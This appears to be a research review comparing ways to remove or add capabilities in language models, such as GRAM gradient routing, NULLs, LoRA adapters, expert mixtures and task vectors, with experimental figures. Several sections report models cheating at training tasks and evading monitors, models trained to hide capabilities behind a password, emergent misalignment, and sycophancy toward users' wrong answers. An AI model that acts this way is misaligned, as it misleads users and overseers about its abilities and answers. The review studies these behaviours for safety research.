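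Roland and colleagues also tested absorption on scientific text and code, with models of 400 million weights. They hid half of the labels and let every part of the GRAM model learn from the unlabelled half. With the modules off, GRAM's compute ratio on the specialised subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for a model filtered with the same incomplete labels. On general text, GRAM's ratio was slightly lower, at 0.96 against 0.99. GRAM's advantage on the specialised subjects is large, but the labels were missing at random, so every module still had typical examples to learn from. A real classifier tends to miss unusual or disguised passages, and a module may fail to absorb those same passages.

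### Millions of switches

GRAM needs a new module for each capability, so it would be impractical for a developer who wants to be able to remove any one of millions of documents. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) describes NULLs, a method designed for this purpose. Each layer has a shared backbone and a pool of extra neurons called sinks. A random-number generator chooses a selection of sinks for each source of text, such as a single article, using the article's title as its starting value.

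NULLs never blocks a gradient, so the backbone can learn from every article, but the updates from different articles conflict. An article's sinks are used for far fewer articles, so they get less interference and learn the facts specific to that article first. Once the sinks predict those facts well, little error remains to train the backbone on them. The backbone stores facts that appear in many articles because each of those articles reinforces them.

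Ghosal and colleagues trained a model with a billion weights on about six million Wikipedia articles. Its layers had 500 backbone neurons and 8,000 sinks, and each article used 100 of the sinks. To switch an article off, they activated the sinks of the most similar article instead. The model then lost most facts that appeared only in the switched-off article but kept those that also appeared in others, much like a model retrained without that article. It kept some facts unique to the article, but the retrained model could infer those too.

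In a second experiment, the researchers treated the seven Harry Potter books as one source among thousands of clusters of web pages. With the books' sinks switched off, the model continued the first novel's opening words with a report of a city council meeting. When fine-tuned on part of the books, it recovered the rest about as slowly as a model that had never seen them learned it. By contrast, fine-tuning reversed NPO, a standard unlearning method, within ten steps. The NULLs model and an ordinary model scored about the same on four general tests.

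This kind of separation suits copyright and privacy claims better than dangerous capabilities. Removing one virology article leaves everything that other articles also teach, which is the right result for a copyright claim but does little to prevent misuse. A developer could define all of virology as one source before training, as Ghosal and colleagues did with the novels. Ghosal and colleagues describe handling requests that don't match a predefined source as an open problem.

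Switching off a source also leaves its sinks in the weights, and anyone who has the weights and the source's title could work out which sinks to turn back on. The developer can erase the sinks permanently, but articles share them. In the Wikipedia model, each article uses one in every 80 sinks, so permanently erasing about 55 articles would destroy half of the sinks. NULLs is therefore most practical for a company that keeps its weights private. A GRAM module serves only one subject, so it is easier to delete before publishing a model.

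### Beyond small research models

Gradient routing may also work on unwanted behaviour. Cloud and colleagues trained a simple agent to reach one of two kinds of square on a grid and avoid the other, with feedback on only some attempts. By routing what it learned about each kind to a separate module, they matched other methods that had six times as much feedback. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, apply the idea to language models that learn to cheat at their training tasks. When an automatic monitor detects cheating, they confine the resulting update to an adapter that they later delete. In small models with simple monitors, this could also prevent cheating that the monitors missed.

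The largest tests of confining knowledge so far used Roland and colleagues' GRAM models, which nearly matched filtering on subjects such as virology and cybersecurity at up to 5 billion weights. In their July 2026 summary, Roland and colleagues wrote that the method had not been applied to Anthropic's production models. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* adds that the company is "not sure it ever will be". GRAM would complicate an already difficult training process, and developers would have to choose the modules before an expensive run.

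It is also unclear whether the separation would survive the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. That training teaches the model to use what it has learned in its answers, and if the virology module is on during it, the core might learn some virology from those answers. Keeping the module off would avoid this, but the module might then work poorly with the finished assistant. Roland and colleagues list instruction tuning among their unsolved problems.

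## How are specialised capabilities added to a model that lacks them?

Developers often want a finished model without GRAM modules to do something it cannot yet do well, such as solve mathematical problems or answer questions about recent events. Methods range from retraining every weight to training a small addition while leaving the original weights unchanged.

### Training all the weights

Full fine-tuning and continued pretraining both update the whole model, but continued pretraining uses far more text, up to billions of tokens on the new subject. Neither makes the network larger, so the new capability has to share weights with the old ones. Each update lowers the loss on the new text but can raise it on other text, so the model can lose earlier abilities. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting when it is severe.

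In *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 7 billion weights on 50 billion more tokens, all computer code. Its score on coding tests rose from 1.1% to 21.0%, but its MMLU score fell from 55.9% to 29.5%, not far above the 25% it would get by guessing.

The usual remedy is rehearsal, which mixes general text into the specialised text so that training also keeps the loss on general text low. Roland and colleagues treat the ratio of general to specialised batches as a setting to tune. More general text protects more of the old abilities but leaves less of the training budget for the new one.

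Rehearsal can also happen by accident. In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) continued the pretraining of six models, with 1 to 8 billion weights, on educational web pages collected after each model's original data ended. They then asked the models about news from before and after that date. Five of the six improved on the later news, and five improved on the earlier news. Average scores on 13 general tests changed by no more than one percentage point. Öncel and colleagues attribute this mainly to repetition, since 60–70% of the web addresses in the new collections had already appeared in an earlier one.

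Individual answers changed much more than the averages. On true-or-false questions about the later news, one 7-billion-weight model went from wrong to right on 25.3% of the questions and from right to wrong on 13.1%. Some of this is noise, because a model that is guessing will often change its answer. The models with the most pretraining for their size tended to gain least, though one of the six did not fit the pattern. If the pattern holds more widely, adding knowledge this way will be harder in heavily trained models.

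### Adapters

LoRA, which Fu and colleagues used to suppress capabilities, can also add them. If W is a frozen weight matrix and B and A are the adapter's two thin matrices, the model uses

W′ = W + γBA,

where γ is a fixed scaling factor. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds 16,777,216 weights. At rank 16, B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Together they have 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 parameters, or 0.78% as many as W. B starts at zero, so the adapter has no effect until training changes it, and taking the adapter off restores the original model exactly.

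An adapter with so few parameters can store only a limited amount of information. Tan, Du and Feng (2026) measured this limit in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* by training adapters on random strings of tokens. Random strings contain no pattern to learn, so a model can only predict them better by storing them. In a model with 2.2 million weights, LoRA stored between 2.0 and 3.4 bits per trainable parameter, compared with 3.95 when they trained all the weights. At 3.4 bits each, the 131,072 parameters in the example above could store about 446,000 bits, or 56 kilobytes. Adapters on the feed-forward layers stored about 50% more than adapters of the same size on the attention layers.

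Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, compared LoRA with full training on a 7-billion-weight Llama 2 model. They continued its pretraining on up to 20 billion tokens of Python code or mathematical web pages, then tested the new skill and the model's earlier ability in common-sense and science questions. These are the best scores on the new skill, with the earlier abilities measured at or near the end of training:

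| Training text | New skill, all weights | New skill, LoRA at rank 256 | Earlier abilities, all weights | Earlier abilities, LoRA at rank 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python code | 26.3% | 22.4% | 54.5% | 61.7% |
| Mathematics | 29.3% | 20.3% | 61.3% | 61.6% |

LoRA learned less than full fine-tuning in both code and mathematics, but it preserved the model's earlier abilities noticeably better only when the new subject was code. The mathematical pages were mostly English sentences, so training on them disrupted those abilities less with either method. When Biderman and colleagues instead fine-tuned on about 100,000 questions and answers, LoRA at rank 256 matched full fine-tuning on code (49.8% against 49.7%), while the more common rank of 16 reached only 35.8%.

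Adapter capacity explains much of this. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) reports that LoRA learns as well as full fine-tuning on instruction and reasoning datasets of ordinary size, but falls behind when the dataset holds more than the adapter can store. Öncel and colleagues found that LoRA with a high enough rank matched full training even for continued pretraining. The web pages they used resembled the models' earlier training data, so the adapters probably had less to learn than those of Biderman and colleagues. Models with equal scores can still differ internally, since Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues found in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2025) that the two methods leave weight matrices with very different structures.

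### Separately trained experts

A developer can give each subject more capacity by training a separate expert for it. An early example, *DEMix Layers* (Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues, 2021), gave every feed-forward layer eight parallel experts, one for each source of text, such as court opinions or medical papers. The experts share the attention layers. When the source of a new text is unknown, the model estimates how likely the text is to belong to each source and mixes the experts in those proportions. Cloud and colleagues used DEMix as a comparison for gradient routing.

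To add a subject, Gururangan and colleagues copy the expert for the most similar subject and train only the copy. The rest of the model does not change, so existing knowledge is not lost. Adding eight experts to their smallest model lowered its average perplexity on the eight new subjects from 21.4 to 16.0, and perplexity on the original subjects also fell very slightly.

Withdrawing an expert works less completely. With all the experts active, the small model's average perplexity on its original subjects was 18.2. Switching off the expert for the subject being tested raised this to 28.5, compared with 30.6 for models that had never trained on that subject. The shared attention layers had learned from every subject, so Gururangan and colleagues do not guarantee that withdrawing an expert removes everything it was trained on.

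In *Branch-Train-Merge*, Li, Gururangan and colleagues (2022) train a seed model, copy it once for each subject, train each copy separately on that subject's text, and combine the copies' predictions. The copies share no parameters, so deleting one removes everything the system learned from that subject's text, provided the seed had not trained on it. When the seed had trained on all eight subjects, deleting the relevant copy raised average perplexity by 9.4, from 17.2. When the seed had trained only on JavaScript code, perplexity rose by 13.6, from 19.2. The system can still know something about a deleted subject, because the other copies may have learned it from related text.

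Running many whole models at once takes a lot of compute, so *Branch-Train-MiX* (2024) merges the experts into one network. It keeps their feed-forward layers separate, averages their attention layers, and then fine-tunes the result. The merged system is easier to use, but an expert can no longer be removed cleanly because every expert has contributed to the averaged layers.

FlexOlmo keeps the single network and restores the clean withdrawal. Shi and colleagues first trained a public model on a trillion tokens of web text. The owner of a private dataset takes this model, freezes it, and adds a second copy of its feed-forward layers. Only that copy learns from the private data, along with a short list of numbers that helps a router decide which tokens to send to it. Because every owner trains alongside the same frozen model, the copies work together afterwards even though nobody trained them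 together. Shi and colleagues built a system from the public model and seven such experts, and compared it with models that they had trained further on one dataset in the ordinary way. Scores are out of 100:

| Model | MMLU | Mathematics | Code | News writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public model | 55.9 | 8.2 | 1.1 | 76.0 |
| Trained further on mathematics | 50.6 | 53.1 | 15.8 | 42.6 |
| Trained further on news | 36.4 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 77.7 |
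| FlexOlmo | 60.4 | 48.5 | 17.2 | 80.7 |

FlexOlmo gained nearly all of the specialists' skill without losing other skills as they did. It is also much larger, with 37 billion weights, 20 billion of them active for any one token. When Shi and colleagues withdrew the news expert, the system got worse at writing news and hardly changed on other tasks. They had used a classifier to remove news from the public model's training text, so the only news in the remaining system's training text should be what the classifier missed.

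### Adding and subtracting changes in the weights

Fine-tuning also leaves behind something a developer can reuse, namely the difference it made to each weight. A task vector is the list of these differences:

τ = fine-tuned weights − original weights.

Suppose fine-tuning on mathematics moves one weight from 0.50 to 0.58, so its entry in the task vector τ is 0.08. Adding τ to the original model gives it the mathematical skill, and adding half of τ, which sets this weight to 0.54, should give a weaker version of the skill. For a LoRA adapter, the task vector of each matrix is γBA. A developer can also add several task vectors in the hope of getting several skills without further training.

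Averaging models is a special case of this. If each expert i consists of the seed's weights plus its own task vector τᵢ, and the shares wᵢ add up to 1, then

w₁(seed + τ₁) + w₂(seed + τ₂) + … = seed + w₁τ₁ + w₂τ₂ + …

Li, Gururangan and colleagues' results on averaging therefore show how well task vectors combine. Averaging experts of 1.3 billion weights in equal shares gave a perplexity of 18.0 on the training subjects, worse than the 14.2 of an ordinary model trained with the same amount of computation. Choosing the shares to suit each subject lowered the perplexity to 13.4. Averaging failed for experts that had not started from a shared, partly trained seed, giving perplexities in the thousands.

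Task vectors for different skills can also interfere with each other. When Shi and colleagues averaged their specialist models, the merged model scored 17.5 on mathematics, compared with 50.4 for the mathematics specialist. Roland and colleagues found that performance generally dropped when they added more than one LoRA adapter to the same model.

Subtracting a task vector, τ, should weaken a skill. Lizzo and Heck's survey of unlearning describes this method, with τ calculated on the forget set. In the example, it would set the weight to 0.42. Subtraction avoids the runaway loss of gradient ascent, but τ contains everything the copy learned from the forget set, so subtracting it can also damage harmless skills such as writing scientific prose. The method is also unlikely to withstand a relearning test, since fine-tuning on similar text would tend to move the weights back along τ.

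### Teaching a capability or bringing it out

Apart from subtraction, these methods add capabilities and remove only what the model happens to forget. If a developer fine-tunes a general model to be a chemistry tutor, the tutor keeps any ability the general model had to write malware. Starting small and adding skills therefore keeps unwanted capabilities out only if the base model lacks them, for instance because the developer filtered its training data.

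It is hard to tell whether a base model lacks a capability, because a poor test score may mean that the capability is absent or that it is latent in the weights. Fine-tuning raises the score either way, by teaching an absent capability or eliciting a latent one. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) trained models to hide a capability unless the prompt contained a password. Fine-tuning was the best way to recover the capability without the password. Showing the models worked examples helped somewhat, but directly altering their activations did not work well. A developer who has only tried prompting a base model therefore has weak evidence about what it lacks.

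The amount of training needed is more informative. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned only a small, randomly chosen set of each model's parameters. Training 10 to 100 parameters closed up to half of the performance gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95% of it. Even the rank-16 adapter for a single matrix described above has more parameters. An update this small can hardly contain a whole new skill, so most of the skill must already have been in the model.

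In later work, *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026), the researchers measure how much a model learns in bits. The model predicts each training answer before training on it, and the loss on that answer, expressed in bits, is the cost of the prediction. The excess description length is

EDL = total cost of the n training answers − n × average cost of a new answer after training.

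Suppose two models start by guessing among four options, so that encoding each correct answer takes 2 bits, and both finish at 0.2 bits per answer after 1,000 examples. The first improves fully after five examples, so encoding its training answers takes 5 × 2 + 995 × 0.2 = 209 bits. Subtracting the 200 bits that 1,000 answers would take at the final rate gives an EDL of 9 bits. The second improves steadily, averaging 1.1 bits per answer, so its EDL is 1,100 − 200 = 900 bits. Both models have the same scores before and after training, but training probably brought out a latent capability in the first, while the second had to learn one.

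A single example can be enough to elicit a capability because it may show the model which of its abilities to use. A model asked "What is 2 + 2?" could reasonably reply "4" or "a simple addition problem", and one example shows which kind of answer the developer wants. When a model is being taught a skill with many parts, new examples become more valuable as it nears the point where it has seen every part, and less valuable after that. *Bits That Count* (2026) measured the information needed for elicitation and teaching on tasks including arithmetic, reading comprehension and science questions, and found that elicitation needed orders of magnitude less than teaching a model to a comparable level.

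The boundary between the two is not sharp, however. Marosi and Antal's chess models, for example, needed little direct training to respond to check because the rest of their chess training had already taught them much of the skill. A low EDL shows that a capability is easy to obtain, which matters most for misuse, but it does not show that the model already had the finished skill. EDL also depends on the training procedure, and learning the expected answer format can distort it early in training.

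The type of training affects how much a developer can teach a model. Reinforcement learning scores a model's own attempts, and Thinking Machines Lab estimates that each attempt provides about one bit of information. In one of its experiments, 10,000 mathematical problems with 32 attempts each provided at most 320,000 bits, and a rank-1 adapter with 3 million parameters learned as well as full fine-tuning. Tan and colleagues planted secret numbers in their training examples to test what each type of training stores. Fine-tuning on the answers stored 92% of the information in two-digit secrets, while reinforcement learning stored none, because the model rarely or never guessed a secret and so earned no reward. Reinforcement learning can strengthen and combine steps a model already takes, but it is a poor way to teach a model new facts.

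### Changes in conduct outside the new subject

Adding a capability can also change how a model behaves in unrelated situations. In the best-known case, researchers fine-tuned models only on insecure code, and the models then gave harmful answers to questions about other topics. This effect, known as emergent misalignment, fits Orgad and colleagues' finding that different kinds of harmful output depend on some of the same weights.

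In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues (2025) tested seven ways to keep a trained behaviour from spreading beyond its intended setting. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, on harmful medical advice and tried to confine the bad behaviour to medical questions. This stands in for any behaviour that is useful in one setting and harmful elsewhere. They limited themselves to about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers to protect the model's general behaviour. Another model scored the fine-tuned model's answers from 0 to 100, and they counted any score below 80 as misaligned because the original model had never scored that low.

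Simply mixing the good examples into the training data did not help, and it made general conduct slightly worse. Giving them more weight did help, but the model then learned less of the medical behaviour. A penalty on drifting from the original model worked better:

total loss = loss on the new task + λ × KL divergence on the good examples.

The KL divergence measures how far the new model's next-token probabilities have moved from the original's, and λ sets how heavily that change is penalised. The divergence is zero if the probabilities are unchanged. If the original model gave two possible tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the new one gives them 0.6 and 0.4, one common form of the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9 ÷ 0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 ÷ 0.4) = 0.23. This penalty and direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, gave the best combinations of medical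 behaviour and good general conduct, though neither removed the trade-off between the two.

Their other experiment used training data with nothing harmful in it. They taught a Gemma model with 2 billion weights to find greatest common divisors, partly through examples in which a user proposed an answer, always correct, and the assistant confirmed it. The model got better at this and at related arithmetic, but it also became sycophantic, confirming users' wrong answers in mathematics, geography and medicine even on questions it answered correctly when asked directly. The best method here removed from each update the part that lay along the gradient for the good examples. The KL penalty also looked promising, but results varied widely between the six runs.

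The good examples mostly protected behaviour close to their own subject. On problems about greatest common divisors, only examples about greatest common divisors prevented the sycophancy. Azarbal and colleagues found something similar in an artificial task, where a model had learned to name a colour from a position and a trigger word with 100% accuracy. When they reversed the colours for words about positive emotions, accuracy on every other category of word fell to zero. Adding one word from another category usually restored accuracy on that word but on little else. To choose the right examples, a developer therefore needs some idea of where the model's behaviour will change. This can be hard to predict, and emergent misalignment surprised the researchers who found it.

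## Which does better when removal and addition are tested side by side?

Most experiments described so far compare one removal method with another, or one way of adding a capability with another. Roland and colleagues tested both removal and addition on the same data in their July 2026 paper introducing GRAM, the design with removable modules. They used models with 800 million weights.

Their core text contained about 16 billion tokens: 13.4 billion from educational web pages, 2.4 billion of computer code and 160 million from general scientific papers. They added about 40 million tokens each of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp code, so each speciality made up only 0.25% of the text. The general papers were a control for format. Three of the specialities consist of research papers, and a model never trained on research papers might do badly on virology simply because the format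 was unfamiliar.

Roland and colleagues aimed to produce five capability profiles, one with the core alone and four with the core plus one speciality. For filtering, they trained five models from scratch, each on the text for one profile. For GRAM, they trained one model on all the text, with a module for each speciality. For the two additive methods, they first trained a base model on the core text alone. In one method, they froze this base and trained a LoRA adapter for each speciality. In the other, they fine-tuned all the weights of a separate copy of the base for each speciality. For MaxEnt, the unlearning method, they trained a model on all the text and then made it unlearn whatever the profile excluded. Every method except filtering had the same compute budget as the baseline, an ordinary model trained on all the text.

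### Scores at 800 million weights

Roland and colleagues averaged the compute ratios over the five profiles. A ratio of 1 matches the finished baseline.

| Method | General text | Subjects kept | Subjects removed | Removed, after relearning | Training compute | Weights stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.992 | 0.824 | 0.530 | 0.578 | 5× | 5× |
| GRAM | 0.959 | 0.965 | 0.543 | 0.630 | 1× | about 1.25× |
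| Filtered base with LoRA | 0.947 | 0.979 | 0.514 | 0.560 | 1× | about 1.25× |
| MaxEnt | 0.887 | 1.006 | 0.459 | 0.906 | 1× | 5× |

Full fine-tuning of the filtered base performed about as well as LoRA and GRAM, but it requires a complete model for each profile.

Switching off a module and leaving off an adapter both gave results close to those of never training on the subject. MaxEnt had the lowest average on removed subjects before relearning, but its results varied so much between runs that this lead means little. Fine-tuning on 512 text sequences then reversed most of the unlearning, closing 83% of the gap between the MaxEnt models and the baseline, compared with 19% for GRAM, 10% for filtering and 9% for LoRA. This is strong evidence against MaxEnt but not against all unlearning, because Roland and colleagues did not test RepSelect, which resists relearning much better than older methods.

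GRAM probably scores higher after relearning because its shared weights were trained on about half of the specialised batches, so they kept some of the material after the modules were switched off. The weights under a LoRA adapter were not trained on any of it. When the labels are complete, adding an adapter to a filtered base therefore seems to give slightly more thorough removal than switching off modules.

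GRAM and LoRA also beat filtering on the subjects each profile kept, but this may be partly due to how the training text was batched. For the baseline, Roland and colleagues mixed general and specialised text within each batch, meaning the text processed before each change to the weights. For the other models of this size, each batch held only one kind of text. In a check with 200 million weights, using single-kind batches was enough to lower an ordinary model's score on specialised subjects from 1.00 to 0.76. To compensate, they gave GRAM the specialised text three or four times as often, but they describe no such adjustment for the filtered models.

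Scores also varied widely between subjects, which the averages don't show. With only the virology module on, GRAM scored 0.07 on Lisp, 0.65 on nuclear physics and 0.76 on cybersecurity. LoRA's scores followed the same pattern (0.10, 0.60 and 0.72). Lisp looks unlike the other programming languages in the core text, so a model learns little about it from them. Papers on computer security, however, share most of their vocabulary and ideas with ordinary computing papers and web pages. Neither method can remove what a model learns from the general text, and Anthropic warns that some dangerous capabilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them cleanly.

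All these scores measure how well a model predicts text. A developer can't tell from a ratio of 0.76 on security papers whether the model could find a weakness in a real network, and models this small would be poor at such tasks in any case.

### What decides the result

The type of module appears to matter little. In a test using models with 100 million weights, Roland and colleagues built GRAM's modules out of LoRA adapters and gave the filtered base GRAM-style modules instead of adapters. Swapping the modules hardly changed the scores, but changing the training procedure did. The important difference is therefore that GRAM learns the specialised text throughout pretraining, while the filtered base learns it in a separate phase afterwards.

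The conditions at 800 million weights suited that later phase. Each adapter had 49.2 million parameters, more than the 40 million tokens it trained on, and its training was brief. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that LoRA may do worse with longer fine-tuning, as Biderman and colleagues found when they trained adapters on billions of tokens of code.

The additive methods may do worse on general text when specialised text is a larger share of the total. In the children's stories, where four of the 48 topics were specialised, the general score was 0.84 for LoRA and 0.87 for full fine-tuning, compared with 0.94 for GRAM. This is probably because the training budget was fixed. Fine-tuning used two batches of general stories for each specialised batch, so if the topics were about equally common, it took roughly a quarter of the budget and left less for training the base model. With the 800-million-weight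 model, fine-tuning took only a few per cent of the budget.

The stories also show why a low score on removed topics has to be read alongside the general score. LoRA scored lower than filtering on removed topics (0.69 versus 0.78), but it was also worse at stories in general. DEMix, the older design without a shared core, scored only 0.26 on removed topics because it was bad at everything, with a general score of 0.25.

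Whether GRAM or LoRA does better also depends on the details of the experiment. In an earlier conference abstract, which used another name for GRAM, Roland and colleagues wrote that GRAM preserved capabilities better than LoRA. In the July version, the two methods perform about equally well in the main test, and the researchers now describe LoRA with a well-chosen mix of data as a strong competitor.

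### Several capabilities at once

A hospital laboratory might need both virology and nuclear physics, so a developer may want to switch on more than one speciality. Roland and colleagues compared the profile that keeps only virology with one that keeps all four specialities:

| Text | GRAM, virology on | GRAM, all on | LoRA, virology on | LoRA, all on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 0.960 | 0.902 | 0.948 | 0.761 |
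| Virology | 0.985 | 0.948 | 0.951 | 0.780 |
| Lisp | 0.070 | 0.843 | 0.103 | 0.844 |
| Cybersecurity | 0.760 | 0.949 | 0.723 | 0.790 |
| Nuclear physics | 0.650 | 0.963 | 0.601 | 0.829 |

GRAM's modules combined well, with a small loss on general text and virology, but the LoRA adapters interfered with one another. With all four adapters on, the model was only slightly better at cybersecurity than without the cybersecurity adapter, and it was clearly worse at general text and virology.

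One possible explanation is that the adapters learned overlapping corrections. For example, the adapters for virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics might each raise the score of the phrase "et al." by 2, because all three trained on research papers. That increase is right when one adapter is on, but with all three on the score rises by about 6, and the model predicts the phrase far too often. GRAM's shared core also learns from some of the specialised text, so it can store what the papers have in common just once. Roland and colleagues have no firm explanation, and GRAM's result surprised them because they had never trained it with all its modules on.

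They report results for six of the sixteen possible profiles: the core alone, the four with one speciality, and the one with all four. The other ten, with two or three specialities, should fall somewhere in between, but this is a guess.

Both methods also allow partial access. Instead of switching a module fully on or off, Roland and colleagues multiplied its output by a number t between 0 and 1:

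output = core + t × module.

As t increased from 0 to 1, the score on the module's subject rose smoothly to nearly the baseline's level, and the score on general text stayed flat. LoRA adapters behaved the same way when used one at a time.

### When half the labels are missing

Both additive methods depend on a clean base, so they inherit the mistakes of the filter that produced it. Roland and colleagues included LoRA in their 400-million-weight test with half the labels hidden, and its base learned from the unlabelled half as if it were general text. With every speciality switched off, the scores were:

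| Method | General text | Subjects removed | Removed, after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.957 | 0.600 | 0.760 |
| Filtering | 0.986 | 0.851 | 0.851 |
| Filtered base with LoRA | 0.986 | 0.854 | 0.857 |

Leaving off the LoRA adapters worked no better than the faulty filter, because the base model had already learned the specialities from the unlabelled text. However, GRAM's advantage over filtering shrank from 0.25 to 0.09 after relearning, so some of what GRAM appeared to have lost was easy to recover.

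Roland and colleagues also had to change GRAM's design for this test. They reduced the core's feed-forward layers to 95% of the baseline's size and each module to 1.25%, an eighth of its size in the main experiment. A developer would therefore need to know roughly how complete the labels were before starting an expensive training run.

### From 50 million to 5 billion weights

Roland and colleagues repeated the comparison at seven model sizes for the profile that keeps virology and removes the other three specialities. They increased the training text in proportion to model size and kept the specialised text at 1% of the core. They trained the two largest sizes only once each.

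| Weights | Removed: filtering | Removed: GRAM | Removed: LoRA | Relearned: filtering | Relearned: GRAM | Relearned: LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 0.665 | 0.704 | 0.652 | 1.051 | 1.089 | 1.024 |
| 100 million | 0.581 | 0.599 | 0.565 | 0.945 | 0.987 | 0.936 |
| 200 million | 0.540 | 0.567 | 0.525 | 0.787 | 0.843 | 0.780 |
| 400 million | 0.500 | 0.517 | 0.489 | 0.661 | 0.719 | 0.658 |
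| 800 million | 0.491 | 0.494 | 0.476 | 0.579 | 0.613 | 0.566 |
| 2 billion | 0.427 | 0.434 | 0.415 | 0.474 | 0.502 | 0.459 |
| 5 billion | 0.419 | 0.420 | 0.410 | 0.449 | 0.448 | 0.437 |

All three methods removed more as the models grew, and GRAM and LoRA stayed close to filtering throughout. Rathi and Radford found the same trend for filtering when they removed medicine. Roland and colleagues suggest a similar reason for it, which is that a larger baseline learns more of the subject itself and a filtered model can't. The trend is relative to a baseline that also improves with size. Roland and colleagues point out that the larger models are still better in absolute terms at the removed subjects than the smaller ones.

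The relearning scores need more caution, because the sample stayed at 512 sequences for every model size. That was about 22% of the text the baseline had seen on each speciality for the smallest models, enough to lift the filtered model above the baseline, but only 0.2% for the largest. Some of the apparent gain in robustness must come from giving the attacker relatively less to work with. The result is encouraging about attackers who can only gather a little material. We can conclude less from it about attacks like the one O'Brien and colleagues simulated, which used 305 million tokens, more than the 5-billion-weight baseline saw of any one speciality in its whole training.

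The largest GRAM model scored unusually high for the series on virology, the subject it was meant to keep. It scored 1.506, compared with 1.006 for filtering and 1.048 for LoRA. Taken literally, it was as good at virology as the baseline would have been after 50% more training. Roland and colleagues attribute this to how they filled their batches. At this size, they switched GRAM to batches that mixed general and specialised text, which removed a handicap the smaller GRAM models had trained under, but they kept giving it the extra specialised text that had made up for that handicap. They believe that without the extra text its score would have been close to filtering's. Their explanation is plausible, because in their check with 200 million weights, mixed batches raised GRAM's score on kept subjects from 0.75 to 1.11 without any extra text.

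GRAM's general score was below filtering's at every size, and LoRA's was slightly below GRAM's. The differences were small and, at most sizes, within the margin of error. At 5 billion weights, the scores were 0.977 for filtering, 0.957 for GRAM and 0.942 for LoRA. If a training run cost $100 million, GRAM's score would be equivalent to losing about $4 million of computation.

### The cost of each profile

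A loss of that size is a small drawback compared with having to train several models. Filtering would need sixteen full training runs to cover every profile possible with four specialities, and 1,024 runs with ten. GRAM needs one run in total. At 800 million weights each, sixteen filtered models would hold 12.8 billion weights. The GRAM model holds about 1 billion, with 800 million shared weights and four modules of 49.2 million each.

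GRAM saves much less training when the alternative is adding specialities to a filtered base model. For full fine-tuning, Roland and colleagues used four batches of general text for each specialised batch, so teaching one speciality to a copy takes about 200 million tokens, or 1.25% of a pretraining run. Each speciality appears in eight of the sixteen profiles, which makes 32 rounds of training, or 40% of a run. A developer could therefore build all sixteen models with about 1.4 runs of training, including the base model's own run, if learning several specialities together takes as long as learning them one after another. The developer would still have to store and serve sixteen complete models, and avoiding this is the largest saving from using modules.

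Developers could also train one LoRA adapter for each combination of specialities, which would avoid the interference and most of the storage. Roland and colleagues did not try this. It would be practical for fifteen combinations but not for a thousand. Many developers would need far fewer profiles. A company that only wants a public version and a version for vetted users could filter the data, train one model and fine-tune a copy on the text it removed. Such a company would mainly have reason to choose GRAM if it doubted its data labels.

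### Checks since July 2026

Nobody appears to have replicated the comparison independently. Roland and colleagues say that GRAM's two advantages over LoRA, in combining capabilities and coping with missing labels, come from isolated experiments and may not hold in general. One reader of their post asked whether GRAM would still be useful once models can keep learning after release or infer missing knowledge. The same question applies to filtering and to a filtered base with adapters, since all three methods rely on the model lacking the knowledge.

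In the closest follow-up, *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) used larger models to extend the work on confining cheating to a removable adapter. In an 8-billion-weight model trained by reinforcement learning on arithmetic puzzles, deleting the adapter reduced cheating from as much as 38% of attempts to almost none. They also fine-tuned a 32-billion-weight model on examples of programming work that included cheating. After they deleted the adapter, the model never cheated, even when prompts encouraged it to, and it solved as many tasks as a model trained on examples with all the cheating filtered out.

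These experiments show that routing can work during later training and in larger models than GRAM's, but the routing confined a behaviour rather than knowledge learned in pretraining. None of the models in the 800-million-weight comparison went through the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

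## Can a strong specialist be built without first building a generalist?

Every model in Roland and colleagues' main comparison learned from general text as well as any specialities it was given. A developer could instead build a system that never has broad abilities, such as a program that only plays chess. Researchers call this narrow AI.

Michaud and colleagues give several reasons for wanting strong narrow systems. A coding assistant with no knowledge of Roman history or home cooking could be smaller and cheaper to run. It might also have fewer dangerous capabilities, and researchers might find it easier to understand how it works or to verify that it has a required property. Finally, a system needs a wide range of skills to operate independently in the world, so relying on many narrow tools may reduce the risk of people losing control of AI.

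For the last argument they cite Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). Earlier studies of highly capable AI had usually imagined a single goal-pursuing mind, modelled on an idealised human decision-maker. Drexler starts instead from how people produce AI systems, through research and development, and from what the systems do, which is perform tasks as services. The collection of services can then be general without any one system being able to do everything. Developers could still build agents that act on their own, but these would be one product among many.

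This only works if a system can become very good at one thing without learning much else. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that the most competent systems in any domain today are general, and that most domain-specific models are fine-tuned general models.

### Skills that depend on other skills

Breadth might be necessary because a network can learn some skills only after it has learned simpler ones. Michaud and colleagues tested this with an artificial task based on parity. The parity of a group of bits (zeros and ones) is 1 if the group contains an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. The network receives a long string of bits and has to learn which positions belong to the group.

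Here is a small version of the task. The string is 100011, skill A is the parity of positions 1 and 4, and skill B is the parity of positions 2 and 6:

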